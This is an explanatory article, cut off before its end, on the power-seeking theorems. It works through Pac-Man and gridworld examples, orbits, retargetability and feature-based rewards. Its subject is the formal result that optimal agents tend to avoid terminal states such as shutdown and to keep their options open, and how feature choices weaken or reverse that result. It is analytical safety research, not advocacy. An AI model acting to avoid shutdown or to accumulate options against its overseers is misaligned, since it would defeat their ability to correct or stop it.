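# Power-Seeking Theorems for Rewards over Features and Observations

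## The theorems for rewards over states, and what they assume about goals

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what agents with very different goals have in common. They formalize instrumental convergence, the older idea that whatever an agent finally wants, it will usually do better by staying in operation, gathering resources and keeping its options open, so agents with different goals will pursue these same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for this informally in 2008 and 2012, respectively. For a given environment, the theorems instead compare the number of possible goals for which survival is the better choice with the number for which it is not.

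Two papers supply most of the theory. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved the first results, for agents that act perfectly; the final version appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended them to agents that act imperfectly. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, examines how far such theorems bear on the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. The narrower concern here is that the theorems, in their basic form, let a goal assign any value to each state of the world, regardless of what the states have in common, and hardly anyone specifies goals that way.

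### States, rewards and policies

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A reward function R assigns a number to every state, so one can write it as a list r with one entry per state. A policy picks an action for each state. A reward t steps away has weight γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1.

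An agent that follows a policy from some starting state passes through a series of states. Add up its visits to each state, with a visit t steps away counting γ^t, and average over chance if the transitions are random. The result is the state visit distribution f, again a list with one entry per state. The value of the policy is then a simple product:

value = f · r, that is, each state's discounted visits times its reward, summed over all states.

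If γ = 1/2 and a policy moves from state s0 to state s1 on the first step and stays there, its visit distribution is 1 at s0 and 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 at s1. If the reward is 3 at s0 and 4 at s1, the policy's value is 3 + 4 = 7 (own arithmetic).

This form is useful because f depends only on the environment and the policy, while r depends only on the goal. The environment determines which vectors are available, and the goal ranks them. A policy is optimal for R if its vector ranks highest.

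As γ approaches 1, the states an agent passes through only temporarily stop mattering, and only the state where it settles or the cycle it repeats forever counts. Turner and colleagues call the policies that do best by this standard average-optimal. A terminal state is one the agent can never leave, usually illustrated by shutdown or "game over".

### Death, an apple and a cherry

Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the counting with a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he lives and can end the game at an apple or a cherry. The only three outcomes are therefore the ghost, the apple and the cherry. A is the set that contains only the ghost, and B is the set that contains the apple and the cherry. The agent has a utility for each outcome and picks the one with the highest utility.

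An agent that gets a reward of 10 for the ghost, 5 for the apple and 0 for the cherry prefers to die. These three rewards can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways.

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | How the row arises | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | starting point | ghost (A) |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | swap ghost and apple | apple (B) |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | swap ghost and cherry | cherry (B) |
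| 10 | 0 | 5 | second starting point | ghost (A) |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | swap ghost and apple | apple (B) |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | swap ghost and cherry | cherry (B) |

Four of the six rows favour survival. This would be true for any three distinct values, because the largest is assigned to the ghost in two rows and to a fruit in four.

The six rows form the orbit of the starting utility function, which is the set of all versions of a goal that come from permuting which outcome gets which value. "Goal" here means only the parameter given to the decision procedure. Whether training with a reward gives an agent that reward as its goal is a separate question. Most claims about "most goals" in this literature are claims about orbits. The tendency towards B has strength n when, in every orbit, at least n times as many goals strictly favour B over A as strictly favour A over B. In the table, four goals strictly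 favour B and two strictly favour A, so this orbit supports a strength of 2.

The words "every" and "strictly" need some care, because a goal can give two outcomes the same utility. With utilities 10, 0 and 0, the orbit has only three members. One favours death and two favour survival, so the ratio is again exactly 2. With 10, 10 and 0, the orbit also has three members. The ghost ties with a fruit in two of them, and the third strictly favours survival, so none strictly favours death. With 5, 5 and 5, the orbit has a single member, which is indifferent, and the requirement reduces to 0 ≥ 2 × 0 (own counts).

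Strength n implies a bound that recurs in discussions of these results: at least n/(n+1) of the goals in each orbit weakly prefer B, meaning that B does at least as well as A. Goals that tie satisfy the weak preference by definition. Among the rest, those for B outnumber those for A by at least n to 1, so they make up at least n/(n+1) of that group. Including the ties cannot lower the share. In the first orbit in the table, four out of six goals weakly prefer B, which exactly meets the bound of 2/3.

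A fraction of an orbit is not yet a probability, because it gives every member equal weight. Turner and colleagues compare the members to voters with one vote each, and they add that people may be more likely to specify some members than others.

### Retargetability and the counting theorem

Survival wins in Pac-Man roughly because B has more outcomes than A, but the general theorems count copies of A in B rather than outcomes. B contains a copy of A when some relabelling of the outcomes turns A into a subset of B. Swapping ghost and apple turns {ghost} into {apple}, which lies inside B, and swapping ghost and cherry turns it into {cherry}, so B contains two copies of A. For several copies to count separately, each relabelling must also leave the other copies unchanged, as swapping ghost and apple does with {cherry}. Without a requirement of this kind, the multiple can fail. Turner and Tadepalli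 construct a small decision function with two relabellings available whose tendency has strength 1, not 2.

Copies are a fact about the options. The corresponding fact about the agent is that its decision procedure is retargetable: one can move it from choosing A to choosing B by permuting its goal parameter. Write θ for that parameter and Θ for the plausible set, the set of parameters that count as possible. A procedure is retargetable from A to B by n permutations when, for every orbit, there are permutations φ1, …, φn with three properties:

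- applied to any θ in the orbit for which the procedure favours A, each φi yields a parameter for which it favours B;
- each of these new parameters lies in Θ;
- no two different permutations ever lead to the same new parameter, even from different starting points.

By Theorem 3.6 of the 2022 paper, if a procedure is retargetable from A to B by n permutations, its tendency towards B has strength n.

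The proof works by counting. Suppose k members of an orbit favour A. Applying φ1 to them gives k distinct members that favour B, because a permutation never sends two different parameters to the same place. Applying φ2 to the same k members gives k more, because different permutations never lead to the same parameter. After all n permutations, the orbit has at least n × k members that favour B, against k that favour A. In the Pac-Man table, k and n are both 2, and the two swaps produce exactly the four surviving rows.

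The argument does not involve rewards, optimisation or an MDP. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a procedure whose parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6 and which picks death only when the number is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers retargets it, so its tendency to avoid death has strength 5 (own count). The theorem does require the procedure to be retargetable. Its conclusion fails for a "stubborn" procedure, which picks death whatever the parameter and so cannot be retargeted.

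The step from copies to retargetability holds for any decision rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the options. Suppose such a rule, given some utility function, picks from A more often than from B. Let B1 be a copy of A inside B, and suppose that swapping A and B1 maps the whole menu onto itself, as it does in Pac-Man. If we swap their labels in the utility function, B1 gets the probability that A had, and A gets the probability that B1 had, because the rule depends only on expected utilities. B is now at least as likely as A was, and A is at most as likely as B was, so the rule now picks from B more often than from A.

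Turner and Tadepalli apply this argument to several non-optimal decision procedures. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(utility / temperature), where the temperature sets how noisy the choice is. At temperature 1, with utilities of 10 for the ghost, 5 for the apple and 0 for the other fruit, it picks the ghost with probability 0.993. If the ghost and apple swap utilities, that probability falls to 0.007. An agent that minimises utility also tends to survive, because a fruit has the lowest utility in four of the six permutations. The result is weaker for a satisficer, which picks at random among the options above some threshold. With a threshold of 3, it always survives in the two permutations where the ghost gets 0, and has an even chance of surviving in the other four. Death is never more likely than survival, so the definition still holds.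 The paper also covers quantilisers, which draw at random from the top fraction of options, and agents that sample k options and take the best.

### What the 2021 results cover

In this vocabulary, Turner and colleagues proved tendencies of strength 1 for optimal policies. In these results, the orbits consist of permuted reward functions or permuted probability distributions over reward functions, and the outcomes are visit distributions. There are two kinds of results, which differ in how much the agent cares about the near future.

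One result holds at every discount rate. If the visit distributions available after action a contain a copy of those available after action a′, then a tends to be optimal over a′, subject to a condition on which states the agent can reach by other routes. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave the example of someone with errands to run who can either ask a friend for a lift or tell the friend to get out of their life. Every option after the insult has a counterpart after the request, and the request leaves other options open too. But the match has to be exact at every step, which Turner called a delicate requirement.

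For average-optimal policies the condition is much easier to meet, because only the long-run options have to match. If one set of these options contains a copy of another, and the remaining options worth considering share no states with either, average-optimal policies tend to end up in the larger set. A corollary is that if the agent can reach at least two states in which it could remain for ever, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. For an ordinary state this is a weak result, because the agent may still pass through it, as a robot may cross the centre of a room even if it tends not to stay there. But an agent that enters a terminal state can't leave, so average-optimal policies tend to avoid terminal states altogether, including any that represent shutdown.

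The 2021 paper left open whether more symmetry, such as a million working relabellings instead of one, means a stronger tendency. The 2022 paper shows that it does. If going right offers 500 copies of what going left offers, then within each orbit, going right is strictly better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left is. The earlier results also assume finite MDPs in which the agent sees the full state, a limit that Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

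They also define a measure of how much an agent can do from a given state, which they call POWER. Draw a reward function at random from some distribution, find the value V\* of the best policy from state s, subtract the reward of s itself (the agent is already there and has no control over that), and average over the draws:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(s, γ) − R(s)].

The factor in front keeps POWER finite as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a terminal state has POWER 1/2, the mean of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay for good or move to one neighbouring state and settle there has POWER 2/3, the mean of the better of two draws. POWER depends on the reward distribution, so if the distribution rewards only the terminal state, that state has the most POWER. An action seeks POWER relative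 to another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. Such actions are often optimal for most goals, but the definition doesn't guarantee this. In one of their small environments, going north leads to POWER 3/4 and going north-east to 2/3, yet north is optimal with probability only 1/3.

### Any permutation counts as a goal

Each swap in the Pac-Man table produced a new utility function, and the argument needed every one of those functions to be a goal the agent might have had. Theorem 3.6 explicitly requires this by requiring permuted parameters to lie in Θ. The requirement is easy to miss in the state-level results because it always holds there. Θ is the set of all lists of numbers with one entry per state, and permuting such a list always gives another. Turner's explanation on AXRP also relies on being able to swap rewards freely. If an agent likes dying to ghosts,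 exchanging the reward for that end state with the reward for dying on level 53 gives an agent with a reason to stay alive for a long time.

People who write reward functions rarely have this freedom. A state of a game is a full configuration: the position of every character and whether each pellet has been eaten. A maze with 100 pellets has about 10^30 patterns of eaten and uneaten pellets (own arithmetic), too many for anyone to fill in a table with a reward for each. Designers instead write a short rule over things that a program can detect and count, such as points per pellet. Most permutations of such a rule are no longer rules of that kind. Suppose an agent can finish with 0, 1 or 2 keys and the designer sets a reward of 3 per key, so that the three outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 6. Swapping the first two values gives 3, 0 and 6. This is a valid goal as a reward over states, and the state-level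 theorems count it. But no fixed reward per key produces it, since one key would have to be worth 0 and two keys 6.

A feature is a property of this countable sort. A feature map feat(s) is a function that turns a state into a short list of numbers, such as how many of each item the agent holds. The feature weights α are the numbers that fix how much each feature is worth, and a linear featurised reward multiplies features by weights and adds up:

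R(s) = feat(s) · α.

Turner and Tadepalli use a reward of this form for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets; a sword might be worth 5 and a key 2. If an agent could hold zero to nine of each item, there would be 10,000 inventories. A reward over inventories could set 10,000 numbers independently, while a featurised reward sets only four, and the orbit of a weight vector has at most 24 members (own arithmetic). Theorem 3.6 still applies, since it holds for any Θ, but the permutations now have to swap the values of items, such as a key and a sword, rather than configurations of the game. Θ may shrink further for other reasons, for instance to goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, which is the case Krakovna and Kramar study in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023).

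A reward can also depend on observations, which are what the agent receives at each step in place of the full state, such as a screen image or a sensor reading. A feature map can take observations as input instead of states. Different states may yield the same observation, and a reward over observations must then assign them the same value. Even this mild restriction can remove the tendency to survive. Turner and colleagues assume that Pac-Man's "game over" screen displays the final configuration, so there are thousands of distinct ways to finish. Daniel Filan, who conducted the AXRP interview, asked what happens if the game shows the same screen however it ends. Turner answered that average-optimal policies then need not tend towards staying alive. He agreed that such far-sighted agents are a poor model of how a capable agent would play the game, and suggested looking instead at agents with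 a discount rate that is high but below 1, for which the states along the way still matter.

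## How a reward over features changes what the agent chooses between

A policy's value is f · r, the dot product of its visit distribution and the state rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the weights are the same in every state, so they can be factored out of the sum over states. This leaves a shorter vector for each policy, with one entry per feature. The power-seeking theorems apply to sets of these vectors as they do to sets of visit distributions, but the sets differ, so the strength of the power-seeking tendency can differ too.

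### From visits to feature totals

Write f(s) for a policy's discounted visits to state s, and put R(s) = feat(s) · α into the formula for its value:

value = Σ f(s) × [feat(s) · α] = [Σ f(s) × feat(s)] · α = F · α.

The policy's feature total, F, is the vector we get by multiplying each state's features by the visits to that state and adding up the results.

The earlier policy makes one discounted visit to s0 and one to s1, with rewards of 3 and 4. Suppose the agent holds one key in s0, and one key and two swords in s1. Weights of 3 per key and 1/2 per sword produce those rewards. The feature total is (1, 0) + (1, 2) = (2, 2), and the value is 2 × 3 + 2 × 1/2 = 7, as before (own arithmetic). The total counts two keys because the agent holds one key for two discounted steps, though it never owns two at once.

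Two policies with the same feature total have the same value under every α, no matter how different the states they pass through. Each visit distribution has exactly one feature total, which several distributions can share. An agent with this kind of reward therefore chooses between distinct feature totals.

The theorems carry over because they are about sets of vectors. Turner and Tadepalli state their results for outcome lotteries, which are lists of probabilities, but note that the results hold for any lists of real numbers. Feature totals need this generality because they can have negative entries and need not sum to 1. A is now the set of feature totals available after one choice, and B is the set available after another. A copy comes from relabelling features, and the orbit of a weight vector is the set of its permuted versions. As before, the relabelling must map the whole menu onto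 itself. The permuted weights must also be plausible, and for now every weight vector counts as plausible.

### Three degrees of freedom

A third case falls between a free number for every state and a fixed weight for every feature. The reward can be any function of the features, so each distinct feature vector gets its own number. All three cases fit the formula F · α with a suitable feature map. For a reward over states, feat(s) is a list with a 1 for the current state and 0 elsewhere, so the feature total is the visit distribution and the weights are the state rewards. For an arbitrary function of the features, the list has one entry per distinct feature vector, with a 1 for the current vector and 0 elsewhere.

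For the agent that can finish with 0, 1 or 2 keys, an arbitrary reward function can make one key the best outcome. With a fixed weight per key, one key is never uniquely best, because two are better if the weight is positive and none is better if it is negative. Turner and colleagues call such an option dominated, and an optimal agent never needs to choose it.

Weighted sums of features and other functions of them differ more when outcomes are random. One guaranteed key and a coin flip between two keys and none have the same expected count, so every weighted sum ranks them equally. A function that values 0, 1 and 2 keys at 0, 3 and 10 gives the guaranteed key a value of 3 and the coin flip an expected value of 5 (own arithmetic).

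Restricting the reward thus removes permutations and merges options. Removing permutations makes the orbits smaller, but the theorem is about shares of an orbit, and those shares depend on which options merge.

### The shape gridworld

A gridworld with six squares shows how merging can strengthen a tendency. The agent starts in the middle and can go left or right, and there is no way back. On the left it comes to a blank square, from which it can go on to a triangle. On the right it comes to another blank square, from which it can reach a circle and a star. It may also stay where it is. It maximises average reward per step, so only the square where it settles matters. (It could wait at the start for ever, but the reward there has no bearing on which side is better, so the counts below leave it out.)

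Suppose first that each square has its own reward. An agent that goes left can settle on the left blank or the triangle. One that goes right can settle on the right blank, the circle or the star. Swapping the two blanks with each other, and the triangle with the circle, turns the left set into part of the right set, so right contains one copy of left. A second copy would need two more squares on the right, and only the star remains. It can't reuse the right blank, because the swap of blanks that produces one copy would move the blank out of the other. The theorem therefore guarantees a strength of only 1, so at least 1/2 of each orbit weakly prefers right.

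Now let the reward depend on shapes. The feature map has three entries, for triangle, circle and star, and records which one the agent is standing on. On a blank square all three are 0. The average feature totals are:

- left: (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0);
- right: (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0).

Swapping triangle and circle turns the left set into {(0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0)}, and swapping triangle and star turns it into {(0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0)}. Both of these copies lie inside the right set. They share the zero vector, but permuting the features doesn't change that vector, so each swap leaves the other copy unchanged. Turner and Tadepalli's definition of copies allows this overlap. They note that requiring copies to have no elements in common would exclude cases where the copies share a constant vector. The right set now contains two copies of the left set, so the tendency has strength 2 and the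 guaranteed share rises to 2/3.

| What the reward may be | Free numbers | Left offers | Right offers | Copies | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any function of the square | 5 | left blank, triangle | right blank, circle, star | 1 | 1/2 |
| any function of the shape | 4 | nothing, triangle | nothing, circle, star | 2 | 2/3 |
| weighted sum of shapes | 3 | nothing, triangle | nothing, circle, star | 2 | 2/3 |

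The second row shows that linearity does not cause the higher share. The only effect of using a weighted sum is to fix the value of "nothing" at 0. If "nothing" instead gets its own value and all four values differ, the orbit has 24 members. The highest value falls on the circle or the star in 12 of them, on the triangle in 6, and on "nothing" in 6, where left and right tie (own count). Right therefore still beats left twice as often as left beats right.

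Part of the rise from 1/2 to 2/3 occurs because the theorem counts only whole copies and so understates the state-level tendency. With five different rewards on the five squares, the best square is on the right in 72 of the 120 arrangements, or 3/5 (own count). Turner and Tadepalli conjecture, but do not prove, a version of the theorem with fractional copies, which would give a ratio of 3 to 2 for three outcomes against two. For single reward functions in this gridworld, a check by hand shows that the ratio holds, even when some squares have equal rewards (own count).

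2/3 is an increase even over 3/5. A reward over squares can make the left blank better than every other square, but a reward over shapes has to give both blanks the same value. Each side therefore loses one way of being strictly better. Left goes from two to one and right from three to two, so the ratio of right to left rises from 3:2 to 2:1.

Merging can remove the larger side's advantage. If the star were a second circle, both sides would offer nothing or one shape, and the ratio would fall to 1:1. A feature map that records only whether the agent is alive or dead has the same effect. Rewards over states may favour survival by 1,000 to 1 or more because there are so many ways to be alive, but this map merges them all into one. Swapping its two weights swaps living and dying, so the odds become even. In the shape gridworld, the swap of squares carries over to a swap of shapes because the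 feature map commutes with the swap, which not every map does.

### Why the claim says "at least"

The guaranteed 2/3 includes ties, and how many there are varies from orbit to orbit (own counts):

| Weights to permute | Orbit | Right strictly better | Left strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, −1, −2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
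| −1, −2, −3 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

In the last row, every shape is worth less than a blank square. The agent's best option is to settle on a blank square, and each side has one, so both sides are worth 0 under all six permutations. The whole orbit weakly prefers right, which satisfies the bound, but it also weakly prefers left. For such weights, the result does not predict which way the agent goes, because that depends on how it breaks ties. An agent that picks between the two blank squares at random goes left half the time.

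How much this matters depends on how common such weights are. Suppose the three weights are drawn independently from one continuous distribution, and each is as likely to be positive as negative. All three are negative with probability 1/8. Right is strictly better with probability 7/12 (about 58 per cent), and left with probability 7/24 (about 29 per cent). Independent rewards for the five squares would give 60 per cent and 40 per cent (own arithmetic). So the change from squares to shapes hardly affects how often right is strictly better. It mostly turns cases where left was better into ties, so the ratio can rise even though the strict share for right falls slightly.

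Ties of this kind occur only for agents that care about just the best option. Suppose a Boltzmann-rational agent at temperature 1 chooses among the five squares, with weights of −1, −2 and −3 on the shapes. It is equally likely to pick either blank, but it sometimes picks a shape, and there are two shapes on the right and one on the left. The agent is more likely to go right in four of the six permutations of the weights. In the other two, the triangle has the weight of −1, and the agent goes left with probability 0.54 (own arithmetic).

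### Final-step, average and discounted totals

The derivation above used discounted visits, while the gridworld used averages. A third possibility is that only the last step counts, as when a game pays out for what the player holds at the end. If the agent passes through s0, s1, s2 and so on, the three totals are:

- final-step: feat(sT), where T is the last step;
- average: the long-run mean of feat(s0), feat(s1), feat(s2), …;
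- discounted: feat(s0) + γ feat(s1) + γ² feat(s2) + …

In each case the value is the total times α, so the theorem applies to all three, but the totals differ in how much they depend on the agent's route. A final-step total does not depend on the route, though the agent cannot choose a feature that takes more than T steps to reach. An average total does not depend on anything the agent does before it settles. With discounting, a feature counts for less the later the agent reaches it, which can break a symmetry that the other totals preserve.

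Suppose an agent can reach feature 1 in one step or feature 2 in two, and stays there once it arrives. Its long-run average per step is (1, 0) if it goes to feature 1 and (0, 1) if it goes to feature 2, and swapping the two features turns one into the other. With a discount rate of 0.9, the total for feature 1 is 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9, and the total for feature 2 is 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 8.1. Swapping the features now turns (9, 0) into (0, 9), which the agent can't attain because its total for feature 2 is at most 8.1.

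The missing copy changes what the agent does. With weights (1, 1.05), feature 1 is worth 9 and feature 2 is worth 8.1 × 1.05 = 8.505. With the swapped weights (1.05, 1), the values are 9.45 and 8.1. The agent chooses feature 1 both times, so moving the larger weight to feature 2 doesn't retarget it (own arithmetic). If both weights are negative, delay becomes an advantage. With weights of (−1, −1.05) or their swap, feature 2 is the better choice if the agent has to end up with one of the two. So at this discount rate, there is no general tendency toward either feature across all weights.

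For positive weights, the agent prefers feature 2 when its weight is more than 1/γ times the weight of feature 1. At γ = 0.9, feature 2's weight must be at least about 11 per cent larger, so 5 per cent is not enough. At γ = 0.99, it only has to be about 1 per cent larger. Under weights (1, 1.05), feature 1 is then worth 99 and feature 2 about 102.9, so the two permutations again split evenly between the features. For these weights, the agent's preference switches at γ = 1/1.05, or about 0.952 (own arithmetic).

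Every pair of unequal positive weights has such a changeover point, but no single discount rate below 1 is high enough for all pairs, because two weights can be arbitrarily close. The exceptions become rarer as the discount rate γ approaches 1. If both weights are drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a share 1 − γ of pairs favours feature 1 in both orders, which is 10 per cent at γ = 0.9 and 1 per cent at γ = 0.99 (own arithmetic). Turner and colleagues leave to future work how the chance that an option is average-optimal relates to the chance that it is optimal at a discount rate near 1. In this example the two chances steadily converge, though other environments may behave differently.

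In the shape gridworld, discounting doesn't change the 2:1 ratio if all three shapes are two steps from the start. At γ = 0.9, the agent can collect a discounted total of 8.1 of any one shape, so both copies of the left set are exact. If the star were one step further away, its total would be 7.29, and only the copy that uses the circle would be exact. With weights of 3, 2.9 and 0, the agent would prefer left under three of the six permutations, and the ratio would drop to 1:1 (own arithmetic).

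With discounting, rewards over features still require less of the environment than rewards over states do. Two routes can pass through entirely different squares as long as the agent meets the same amounts of matching features at the same times, whereas rewards over states require the two sides to match square by square, including the blank squares on the way.

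## When a symmetry between states becomes a symmetry between features

When there are only a few feature totals, as in the shape gridworld, one can list them and look for copies. Nobody can do that in a large environment, but people often know something about its layout, such as that one wing of a building mirrors part of another. This symmetry provides a swap of states but not necessarily a swap of features, because one wing may contain a key where the other has nothing. Turner's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, gives a condition under which a swap of states carries over to features.

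### The commutation condition

Let φ be a permutation of states and σ a permutation of features. The feature map commutes with φ if there is some σ such that, for every state s,

feat(φ(s)) = σ(feat(s)).

The condition holds when swapping the states and then reading off their features (the left side) gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping them (the right side).

In the shape gridworld, φ swaps the triangle with the circle and the two blank squares with each other, and σ swaps the triangle feature with the circle feature. The two orders agree on all six squares (own check):

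| Square s | φ(s) | Swap squares, then read | Read, then swap features |
|---|---|---|---|
| triangle | circle | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| circle | triangle | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| star | star | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| left blank | right blank | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| right blank | left blank | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| start | start | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

If the feature map also had an entry for "left half of the grid", the condition would fail. The triangle's features would be (1, 0, 0, 1) and the circle's (0, 1, 0, 0), and reordering the entries can't turn a vector with two 1s into a vector with only one.

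### Why a copy carries over

Suppose B contains a copy of A at the level of states, so φ turns every visit distribution in A into one in B. Write M for the matrix whose columns are the feature vectors of the states, so that a visit distribution f has the feature total Mf. The proof takes three lines:

1. Take any visit distribution a in A. Its feature total is Ma.
2. Swapping the features gives σ(Ma) = M(φa), because M adds up feature vectors and the condition holds for each of them.
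3. φa is in B, so M(φa) is one of B's feature totals.

Thus σ turns A's feature totals into a subset of B's, so B's totals contain a copy of A's. For example, at γ = 0.9, the discounted total for walking to the triangle is (8.1, 0, 0), which σ turns into (0, 8.1, 0), the total for walking to the circle.

These three lines leave out that the definition of a copy requires a permutation that undoes itself when applied twice, as a swap does. Turner shows why with a small example. Let A contain only the vector (0, 5, 10) and B only (10, 0, 5). Moving every entry one place to the right, and the last to the front, turns A into B. An agent that values only the first entry prefers B, by 10 to 0, but one that values only the second prefers A, by 5 to 0, and one that values only the third prefers A, by 10 to 5. Two of the three goals in the orbit therefore favour A, even though a relabelling turns A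 into B. A swap rules this out because it works in both directions, so B gets the value that A had and A gets at most the value that B had.

It is enough to check that φ is a swap, because σ can then be chosen to undo itself too. Applying φ twice changes nothing, so applying σ twice must leave every feature vector unchanged. This means that σ undoes itself unless two features have the same value in every state. If there are such duplicates, we can always choose a σ with the same effect that does undo itself (own derivation).

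The result is Proposition F.289 in the dissertation's appendix. An earlier draft apparently listed it as Proposition D.1, but the published paper by Turner and Tadepalli does not include it, and D.1 there is an unrelated definition. Turner and Tadepalli look for copies among item counts directly and give no general rule for moving from states to features.

### Whole classes onto whole classes

The condition has a simple form when each state belongs to exactly one class and the features indicate which one. Such features are called one-hot, because each feature vector has a single 1 and is otherwise 0. A feature permutation is then a permutation of classes. The condition requires φ to send all members of a class to the same class, and because φ is a permutation, their images fill that class completely.

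This gives a test that needs no search. A permutation can only map a class onto another of the same size, so if only one class has 40 states, every commuting φ maps that class onto itself. The shape features are an example if the three featureless squares count as a fourth class, whose value the linear reward fixes at 0. φ can exchange the triangle, circle and star classes because each has one member, but it must map the class of featureless squares onto itself because no other class has three.

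### What it takes to keep n copies

Turner's proposition covers one copy, which gives a tendency of strength 1. The dissertation leaves the version for several copies as a conjecture. That version follows from Turner and Tadepalli's definition of n copies if every swap involved commutes with the feature map.

Call the copies B1, …, Bn. Each state symmetry φi turns A into Bi and leaves every other copy Bj unchanged. Suppose each φi commutes with the feature map, with σi as the matching feature swap. Then, by the three-line proof, σi turns A's feature totals into those of Bi and leaves those of every other Bj unchanged. This satisfies both parts of the definition, so B's feature totals contain n copies of A's. If φi also maps the full set of options onto itself, σi does the same for the full set of feature totals (own derivation).

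A feature map can therefore reduce the tendency below strength n only if it fails to commute with at least one of the n swaps. The clearest example is the map that records only whether the agent is dead or alive.

Suppose there is one way to be dead at the end and 1,000 ways to be alive. For rewards over outcomes, the 1,000 swaps of death with a living outcome give a strength of 1,000 for survival. Now let the features be dead = (1, 0) and alive = (0, 1). To match the swap of death with the first living outcome, σ would have to turn "dead" into "alive". It would also have to leave "alive" as it is, because the other 999 living outcomes stay where they are. No σ can do both, and the same is true of the other 999 swaps. This also follows from the class sizes, since a class of one outcome can't trade places with a class of 1,000.

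One copy still remains, because the three-line proof applies the condition only to the states that occur in A, and A contains only death. Swapping "dead" with "alive" is its own inverse and turns A's feature total into B's, which gives one copy and a strength of 1. (When commutation holds only on A's states, one has to check separately that σ is its own inverse.) The other 999 copies disappear because all 1,000 outcome swaps now correspond to the same feature swap. Given a goal that favours death, the swaps now all produce the same goal that favours survival, instead of 1,000 different ones.

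The guaranteed share of each orbit falls from 1,000/1,001 to 1/2. Turner also proves that such shares become probabilities if the values are drawn independently from one distribution. Survival is then at least as good as death with probability at least 1,000/1,001 if each outcome has its own value, but the guaranteed probability is 1/2 if there is one value for "dead" and one for "alive".

How much strength is lost depends on which outcomes the features merge, as some variations on the example show (own counts):

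| Ways to be dead | Ways to be alive | What the features record | Strength over outcomes | Strength over features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | dead or alive | 1,000 for survival | 1 for survival |
| 1 | 1,000 | dead, or one of 10 kinds of life | 1,000 for survival | 10 for survival |
| 100 | 1,000 | dead, or one of 10 kinds of life | 10 for survival | 10 for survival |
| 100 | 1,000 | each death separately, or alive | 10 for survival | 100 for death |

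The third row has 100 deaths and 100 members of each kind of life. Swapping all the deaths with all the members of one kind therefore maps a whole class onto a whole class. Ten such swaps commute with the feature map, and the strength stays at 10, although the map merges 1,100 outcomes into 11.

The last row reverses the tendency. An agent whose reward depends on the cause of death, but not on anything it might do while alive, has 100 ways to value some death most and only one way to value life most. The result therefore depends on which outcomes the features distinguish, and the features may not reflect how many more options a surviving agent has in the environment.

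### A ceiling set by the number of features

The number of features also limits how many copies there can be. Suppose a reward has k features and B's totals contain n copies of A's. Unless A and its copies are all identical, they are n + 1 different sets, and each σi exchanges A with one copy and leaves the others in place. Repeated exchanges can put the sets in any of (n + 1)! orders. Each order requires a different permutation of the features, and only k! of those exist. So n + 1 can't exceed k, and counting copies can't guarantee a strength above k − 1 (own derivation).

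The ceiling is 1 for the dead/alive features, where k = 2, and 2 for the three shapes, which the gridworld reaches. For the four item weights in Montezuma's Revenge, it is 3, however large the game. A reward would need at least 1,001 features to guarantee a strength of 1,000. The largest ratios in the state-level theory therefore depend on goals that assign separate values to very many things.

This limits what the method can prove, but survival may still be better than death more often than the count implies. For example, if a dead agent can end up only with nothing and a living agent can end up with either nothing or a key, no weight on keys makes death strictly better, even though there is only one feature.

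### When there is a third option

Options outside A and B can also break the argument, because each swap must map the full option set onto itself. Full commutation ensures that this also holds for features, but commutation on A's states alone doesn't.

Suppose an agent can finish with a key, with a sword, or with a sword and a torch. If each outcome has its own value, the key alone is the best choice as often as the sword alone. If each item has a weight instead, and an outcome's value is the sum of its items' weights, swapping the key and sword features still turns the key's total into the sword's. But the same swap turns "sword and torch" into "key and torch", which the agent can't get.

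Let the weights be 4, 2 and 1 in some order. The key is the best choice in the two of the six permutations where its weight is 4. The sword with the torch is best in the other four. The sword alone is never best, because adding a torch always improves it (own count). Although B contains a copy of A, an optimal agent chooses A more often than B.

If A and B are the only options, this can't happen to an optimal agent. The swap works in both directions, so whenever A is strictly better under the original weights, one copy is enough to make B strictly better under the swapped weights (own derivation).

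### Up or right

The dead/alive example shows that a feature-level copy can exist even when the underlying state swap does not commute with the feature map. In other cases, no state permutation corresponds to the feature swap.

Consider a gridworld in which the features are the agent's coordinates, so the reward is α1 times x plus α2 times y. The agent starts at (0, 0). It can go up to (0, 1), where it has to stay, or right to (1, 0). From there it may go on to (2, 0) and then to (2, 1), and it can settle on any square to the right. It maximises average reward, and the choice is between going up and going right. The averages available are:

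- up: (0, 1);
- right: (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 1).

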